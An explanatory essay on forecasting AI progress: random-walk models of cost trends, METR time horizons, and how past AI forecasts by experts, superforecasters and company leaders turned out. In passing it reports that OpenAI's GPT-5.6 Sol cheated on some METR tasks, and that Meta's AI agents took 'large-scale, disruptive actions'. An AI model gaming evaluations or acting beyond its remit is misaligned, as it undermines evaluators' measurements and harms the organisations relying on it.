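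This simple form makes the range too narrow, for two reasons. First, the size of the noise is estimated from only a few changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 5/3 when *m* is 6. Second, progress shows *autocorrelation*, meaning that an unusually fast year tends to be followed by another fast year, and a slow year by another slow one. The shocks then cancel less, and errors build up. When Farmer and Lafond ignored autocorrelation, their formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. They got a good match by setting *θ*, the link between neighbouring years, to 0.63, where 0 would mean no link.

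The table applies these corrections to the invented case. Multiplying or dividing the forecast price by an entry moves it up or down by one standard deviation. The corrected figures are approximate because the formula that accounts for autocorrelation is less exact for short records.

| Years ahead | Simple formula | With autocorrelation | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
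| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 14 |

### How well the ranges held up

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each using only six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicted. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, but the difference could have been chance for horizons of up to 11 years.

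Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how uncertain a forecast can be even when the trend is long and steady. The price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, to 82 cents per watt in 2013. Extending the trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, with a one-standard-deviation range of 5 to 42 cents. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

Farmer and Lafond made their test easier by removing the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to remove. More than half of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware.

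Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. The yearly drift and noise were 0.10 and 0.15 for solar panels, 0.50 and 0.24 for transistors, and 0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology trade risk against return.

### From a level to a date

The translator has less use for a price in 2031 than for the year in which machines will be good enough, or cheap enough, to take most of the work. The random walk can supply this as well. Suppose the threshold is *D* doublings away, and the technology gains *μ* doublings a year on average, with yearly noise *σ*, also measured in doublings. If the yearly shocks are independent, then

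mean arrival time = *D*/*μ*

variance of arrival time = *Dσ*²/*μ*³

By the expected arrival time, *D*/*μ* years from now, the shocks have built up a variance in the level of *σ*² × *D*/*μ*. Dividing an error in the level by the speed *μ* converts it to an error in time, so the variance is divided by *μ*².

With six doublings to go, a speed of two doublings a year and noise of 0.7, the technology arrives in 3 years on average. The variance is 6 × 0.49 ÷ 8, or 0.37, so the standard deviation is 0.6 years. That forecast is precise by the standards of the subject, but it assumes we know where the threshold is.

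Usually nobody knows the threshold. Clients might accept machine translation of contracts when it makes a tenth as many errors as it does today, or they might wait for a hundredth. If the threshold could be four doublings nearer or further, then at two doublings a year the date moves by 4 ÷ 2 = 2 years either way. Independent uncertainties combine as squares, so adding the 0.6 years from noise in the trend gives a total of √(0.6² + 2²), or 2.1 years. Removing all that noise would narrow the total only to 2.0 years.

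An error in the speed matters more as the threshold gets further away. If the forecaster estimated the speed from six yearly changes, it is uncertain by about 0.7/√6, or 0.29 doublings a year. With six doublings to go, this shifts the date by about five months. With thirty to go, it shifts the date by about two years, as much as the uncertain threshold does. A lasting change of pace can shift the date more than either of these uncertainties. If progress slows to one doubling a year, the six doublings take six years instead of three.

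For change expected within a few years, where the threshold lies usually matters most, and more data on the trend can't reveal it. For distant change, the speed of the trend matters at least as much. People who agree on the threshold can also disagree about the speed, which is why the groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed about the end of 2026 but not about when AI would reach eight hours.

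A fast trend can give a surprisingly precise date for reaching a given level, even when the level on a given date is hard to predict. If we use Farmer and Lafond's estimates and treat the drift as known, a tenfold fall in cost takes 4.6 years for transistors, give or take one year, and 23 years for solar panels, give or take seven. Transistor prices change so quickly that a large error in price corresponds to a small error in time.

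### When could AI finish a year-long task?

That survey used METR's measure of task length, which a planner can project in the same way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

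The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a system works on them. Systems typically complete tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

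METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

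Suppose a planner wants to know when the horizon will reach a working year, or 2,000 hours. From a working week of 40 hours, that is a fifty-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the doublings take just over 20 months, which gives July 2028.

That date depends partly on how long the tasks take humans, and some of those times are only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged, so the doubling time can be reliable even if the horizons are wrong.

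The doubling time depends on which years are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record, which began with models from 2019, and 130.8 days since 2023. The table changes one assumption at a time and takes its noise figure, 0.7, from the invented example.

| Assumption changed | Date for a one-year task |
|---|---|
| None | July 2028 |
| Random noise of 0.7 doublings a year | April to November 2028 |
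| Present level wrong by a factor of 2.3 | March to December 2028 |
| Doubling every 130.8 days | November 2028 |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | December 2029 |
| Threshold four doublings lower or higher | May 2027 to October 2029 |

Allowing four doublings either way around one working year gives a range from about three working weeks to sixteen working years. That range is wide, but people also disagree widely about how long a task an AI system must be able to finish before it could replace an employee. As in the invented case, the required task length is the largest uncertainty in the table, and the choice of trend is the second largest.

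The calculation also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The most recent doublings are a better guide to the next few than the full record since 2019, which includes that easier stretch.

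### When the trend changes

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of AI capability. In June 2024 the highest score was 130, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. Epoch AI finds that the record among models of that generation rose by 6 points a year. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At the earlier rate, the record would have been about 142 by then and would have reached 162 only in late 2029.

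An extrapolation from mid-2024 would have been more than three years late, and many human forecasters made the same mistake. Farmer and Lafond found similar breaks in their 53 technologies, but these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts overall. That is reassuring for someone who makes many forecasts, because the misses can average out, but less so for someone whose plans depend on a single trend. The pace may have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research.

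Trends can also slow in a regular way. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. But the cost of matching a score fell 75-fold a year just after an AI system first reached it, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A hundredfold fall takes about 13 months at the first rate, 21 months at the average rate and three years at the last. The right rate therefore depends on how long AI has been able to do the job. If machines have handled routine manuals well for two years, the translator should expect the cost of that work to fall much more slowly than the average rate.

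Individual cases can be far from the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 40-fold. Earlier researchers disagreed even about the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

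Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and noise suggests that we should expect such misses. They fitted the link with two curves. For a cost that falls 13-fold a year, one curve gives a *K* of about 1 and the other about 2. Even if the drift were known perfectly, one standard deviation after a year would then be a factor of 2.7 to 7. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, because the logarithm of AI's cost is falling about three times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, the fastest case they studied.

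### When the measure runs out

A test stops measuring progress once the best systems can do nearly everything in it. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, so a system's measured horizon could depend on chance results on a few tasks.

Small scoring decisions then have large effects. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over 16 months of progress at the current pace.

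The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November. This makes new measurements possible but can change the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, but a planner who extended both trends for 5.6 doublings would get dates six months apart.

### When the measure is not what matters

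A trend can continue for years without bringing the change people care about. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate jobs. Its human testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new freelancer, whereas an experienced employee knows the client and the project's history. The tasks are mostly software work, and a computer can check the answers. Real jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

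The November update included some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Someone could have forecast every score on that index correctly and still been wrong about whether Epoch AI would need its staff.

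Those results could change quickly, and a task that AI fails today may follow its own trend. But nobody can extrapolate that trend until it has been measured several times. For the translator, the most useful figure to track over time would be the share of clients who accept a machine's draft unchecked, or the fee for checking one, and neither can be inferred directly from a chart of software tasks.

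Falling costs raise a similar problem. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. Another commenter noted that the cost of reaching a test score leaves out the cost of failed attempts, checking and having someone approve the result. Suppose a client pays $10 for a machine translation of a contract and $50 for a translator to check it. If the machine translation becomes 13 times cheaper, its price falls by 92%, but the client's total bill falls by only 15%, from $60 to about $51. The bill will fall much further only if clients stop paying for the check, which depends on how often the machine makes mistakes and who has to pay for them.

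## How forecasts of AI have turned out

Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2026 were too low, but forecasts that it would have little effect on output and employment by then were right. Few of the forecasts scored so far looked more than four years ahead, so they provide little evidence about accuracy over a decade. They do show which kinds of questions people misjudged and by how much.

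### Scores on tests

FrontierMath is a test of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most were too low.

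Todd made his forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Most of the panel expected even less progress than he did. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

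In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after that date come from partly different tests. This does little to explain the error in Todd's forecast, because the best score on the old version had passed 32% a full year early.

Another group forecast the same test almost perfectly. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people of scores for the end of that year. Most were fairly new to professional work on AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

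| Test | What it contains | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer-security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

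On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. On the other four tests, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30, which gives a skill of about two-thirds one year ahead. The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and suggests that some made the mistake of not extending the existing trend, and some wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

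Forecasts from 2022 were much further off. That year, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for four questions, three on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, specialists gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, their average Brier scores are about 0.58 and 0.82, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

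### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was about mathematical research. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

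A median of 2054 means that the researchers thought the problem as likely to be solved before 2054 as after, not that they ruled out 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years implies about a 4% chance over the first 21 months, which is how long the solution took. Even a sound forecaster will sometimes see a 4% chance come true, so this miss would prove little if it were the only one.

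Other forecasters were also too cautious. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. That date is much earlier than 2054, but the question was easier because helping was enough.

Some people expected progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and marks it false. But if each forecast is read as a date, McLau's was about nine months too early and the median researcher's was 28 years too late. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong hides that difference, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to prepare.

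### Revenue, use and danger

Forecasters also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI points out that tripling the true starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

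Forecasts were again too low a year later. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. AI use at work also grew faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

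Public opinion moved much less than the AI Digest's respondents expected. They predicted 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%. The figure rose only to about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been several times more accurate.

For security, the survey used OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the low forecast on weapons is worrying because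 security measures have to be ready by the time a model gains the capability. Respondents doubted that a model could give much help to people with little training, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could.

### Output and jobs

In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

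This can be reconciled with the growth in revenue because the total is still small relative to the economy. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year. Even if all $100 billion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue came from the United States, it would equal a third of 1% of GDP. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but the gains would have to be many times what they pay to stand out in national figures.

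People who predicted rapid job losses have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as failed a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. A decade after his warning, AI has changed what radiologists do, but hospitals still employ them. The ledger also marks as failed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Some employers have tried to move faster than the technology allowed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a news report on Meta's abandoned plan to reorganise around AI, which would have shrunk some teams by 60%. The report said Meta's AI agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

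But stable totals can hide losses among particular groups. According to the headline result of a Stanford study from August 2026, cited on the same page, entry-level employment was down 19% in the fields AI affects. If these beginners made up 3% of all employees, a 19% fall would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, which ordinary hiring elsewhere could easily offset. The result fits what has happened in translation, where headcount held up while the simpler jobs that beginners used to learn on disappeared. The fall in entry-level employment doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause, since employers who expect a weak year also tend to cut junior hiring first.

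The economic forecasts deserve only limited credit, because "no large effect yet" is the baseline for questions of this kind and is nearly impossible to beat over short periods, as it was for nuclear proliferation over five years. An economist who thinks AI will never matter much and an engineer who expects upheaval in 2032 would both have forecast a normal 2026, so the result doesn't help us decide which of them to believe about 2032. It does count against predictions of mass unemployment by now, and against the assumption that employment must change as soon as AI test scores do.

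The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except on revenue. That is a large exception, because customers don't usually keep paying for something useless. The evidence so far suggests that forecasters underestimated how quickly capabilities would improve and how quickly AI would be deployed, at least at first, but were right that transformation would not have begun yet.

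### Which forecasters did best

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

The experts' lead over superforecasters appears in other data, but only on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores all 38 questions from 2022 that had come due by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Part of the experts' lead on AI may come from a tendency to expect more progress,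 which makes a group look better whenever progress is faster than expected and worse whenever it is slower. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that the two groups usually forecast similar progress, but that experts tend to expect more where they differ.

Nearly all the individual forecasters in the tournament did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not enough to beat the trend. Someone who has to use other people's forecasts is therefore better off with the median of many than with the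 most impressive individual's, and it is worth comparing both with a trend line.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast higher AI test scores for the next year than the other respondents did, but they were no more accurate, and possibly slightly less. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of human extinction. Accurate forecasts for 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

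One of the most accurate forecasts on Todd's list is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and progress accelerates sharply. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

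Some delay relative to the scenario was broadly to be expected, because it is built around the *mode*, the single most likely date, rather than the median. The median is later because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive decades late. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same forecasters, moved their forecasts slightly earlier. The most dramatic parts of the scenario still lie ahead, and a good match on its opening chapters may be weak evidence for them. The opening mostly extends trends that were visible in 2025, while the later parts depend on AI speeding up its own development.

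How accurate company leaders have been depends on how their predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five high-profile predictions and counts one as a success, the Olympiad gold medal. The failures include a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within months, and one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger picks the most high-profile predictions and counts them as failures if they come true late, while Todd allows an extra year. Households that took "within six months" literally would have prepared too early, but much of what followed would have surprised them if they had ignored the leaders altogether.

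### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his errors mainly on giving too much weight to an old trend. The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. Choosing the midpoint was defensible because it limited the largest possible error. But if progress is going to follow one trend or the other, the midpoint describes neither outcome well. A better forecast would have given a range wide enough to include both.

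People rarely give wide enough ranges. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked respondents for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of human contestants an AI system would beat in a programming contest. Respondents could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, before any of them had come due.

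The other mistake Todd admits is treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. If progress is steady in proportional terms, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. But a score of 60% can't double, so a better scale is the *odds*, the share of problems a system solves divided by the share it doesn't.

Forecasts of the FrontierMath score depend heavily on the scale used. The score rose from 2% to about 41% by the end of 2025. A straight line through these points reaches 70% by September 2026, well below the actual 94%. Extrapolating the odds comes much closer. They rose 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69, and nine more months at that rate bring the score to 91%. This success is partly luck, though, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% around the time the forecasts began. Starting from 24%, the odds only doubled during 2025, and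 the same method predicts 55%. Using the right scale removes one error, but the forecaster still has to choose a starting point and can tell which was best only in hindsight.

Many forecasters also discounted what people inside the AI companies were telling them. When Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by that year, many readers accused him of believing company hype. One reader objected that Amodei had said something like AGI was two to three years away, and 20 months later was still saying two to three years. Company leaders also use their forecasts to raise money, which is another reason for distrust. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the average expert's slower expectations with Amodei's prediction in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything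 by 2026 or 2027.

These are good reasons to discount the leaders' dates, but weaker reasons to ignore what the leaders know. People inside a company see its next models months before anyone else does, and that knowledge is most useful over the periods for which Todd found the leaders nearly right. It should help much less in predicting when a hospital or a court will rely on machine translation, because AI companies have no early view of that. A reader can reasonably give the leaders' forecasts some weight for AI models' test scores next year and very little for employment in 2035.

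### Will the next forecasts be too low as well?

Todd's title is broader than his evidence. He covers 18 months, all of them after the pace of progress had increased. If a group of forecasters misjudges one change of pace, it will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, and the separate misses will look like independent confirmation. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in its table are closely related, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. When *n* errors each have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

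*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. Five tests with a correlation of 0.8, to take an invented figure, are worth 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2 tests. The list of misses is long, but it may amount to little more than a single surprise.

The timing of the scorecard also favours its conclusion, because any count made partway through a forecast period will contain too many underestimates. Todd published in October 2026, when many of the forecasts had until the end of December. A forecast of $90 billion by December can be proved too low in July, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion was still open in October. The bias doesn't affect forecasts for 2025, which had all come due, and several of those were also too low.

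How forecasts turn out also depends on which questions are asked. People who write surveys about AI tend to pick tests on which scores are rising, because a test that no system can begin to solve, or that every system has mastered, makes a dull question. Those rising scores were the most likely to climb quickly when progress sped up. Slower changes, such as whether an employer would trust an AI system with a whole job, seldom had a number to forecast. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, did make a forecast of this sort, predicting that no single system would manage more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct.

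Older evidence is mixed. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT's release and judged them, on the whole, "just right". According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Forecasters have also overestimated some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

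Forecasters can learn from their mistakes, which makes their next error harder to predict. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped making two mistakes, splitting the difference between trends and reading percentages on the wrong scale, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone who now adjusts such forecasts further may be correcting an error that is no longer there. Still, the underestimates began with forecasts from 2022 and recurred in 2025 and 2026 among different people answering different questions. This record is enough to reject the common belief that experts habitually exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do, but it does not justify moving every date in a plan earlier by a fixed amount. The case for doing so is weakest for jobs and public finances, where the cautious forecasters have been right.

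### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast events in the near future about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the benchmark's leaderboard were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-placed system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and produces a probability.

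The forecasting site Metaculus ran a more direct comparison. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, compared with −20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the gap narrowed to −0.26 in the summer, well within what chance could produce. The best individual forecasters are still human, but only four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system in the summer, down from nine in spring. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

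The claim of parity has critics. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that many of the questions that supposedly need judgment can be answered from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also suspects some systems of copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices available to them, and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better. Neither the machines nor the superforecasters have therefore shown any skill beyond the market price on those questions, although that price is a far tougher baseline than "no change".

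AI systems are no better than people at forecasting AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one in September. Metaculus reminds its AI systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most subjects, but it is a handicap in forecasting AI, which has recently been changing fast.

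Planners often need a *conditional* forecast, which gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens first. The translator might ask an AI system, "If I train in medical translation, will I earn more in three years?" About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind superforecasters but expected gradual improvement.

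Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the translator's question. People who retrain may earn more because they started with more savings and better clients, rather than because they retrained. To find out what retraining does, a forecaster has to compare the same person's prospects with and without it, but nobody can observe both. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and replay the game from there many times.

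The spring tournament's questions were about events due within five months, and no AI system has a record of ten-year-old forecasts that anyone could score. Until AI systems have such a record, the translator can use an AI system to estimate next year's fees, but has no evidence that its estimate for 2036 is better than a guess.

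## Setting the horizon: what can be foreseen one, five and twenty years ahead

Most forecasts that have been scored looked less far ahead than 2031 or 2046, so forecasts of AI's effects in those years must rest partly on reasoning about why forecasts fail. The direction of a change is the easiest thing to foresee, and it can get easier further ahead. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of solar panels falls by 0.10 a year on a logarithmic scale, with yearly noise that has a standard deviation of 0.15. If those figures are exact and the years are independent, panels have a 75% chance of being cheaper after one year and a 98% chance after ten, because the trend grows in proportion to the number of years and the noise only in proportion to their square root. But the size of the fall gets harder to predict, as the one-standard-deviation range widens from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 1.6.

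Forecasting when a change will happen also requires a threshold and a speed, and forecasting its consequences requires anticipating how people will respond. The translator can be nearly sure that machine translation will be better and cheaper in 2036, but the effect on the translator's income depends on how many colleagues leave the trade and whether clients order more translation once it costs less.

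### What the dates refer to

The term AGI covers several different events. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. One requires a system to do the work of most professions as well as a typical worker, while another requires it to match the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score systems on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Such a score is hard to interpret because AI's abilities are uneven. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% are.

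The dates 2047 and 2116 both come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.). Assuming that science continued undisrupted, the researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. They gave even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to the time that deployment takes, but both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

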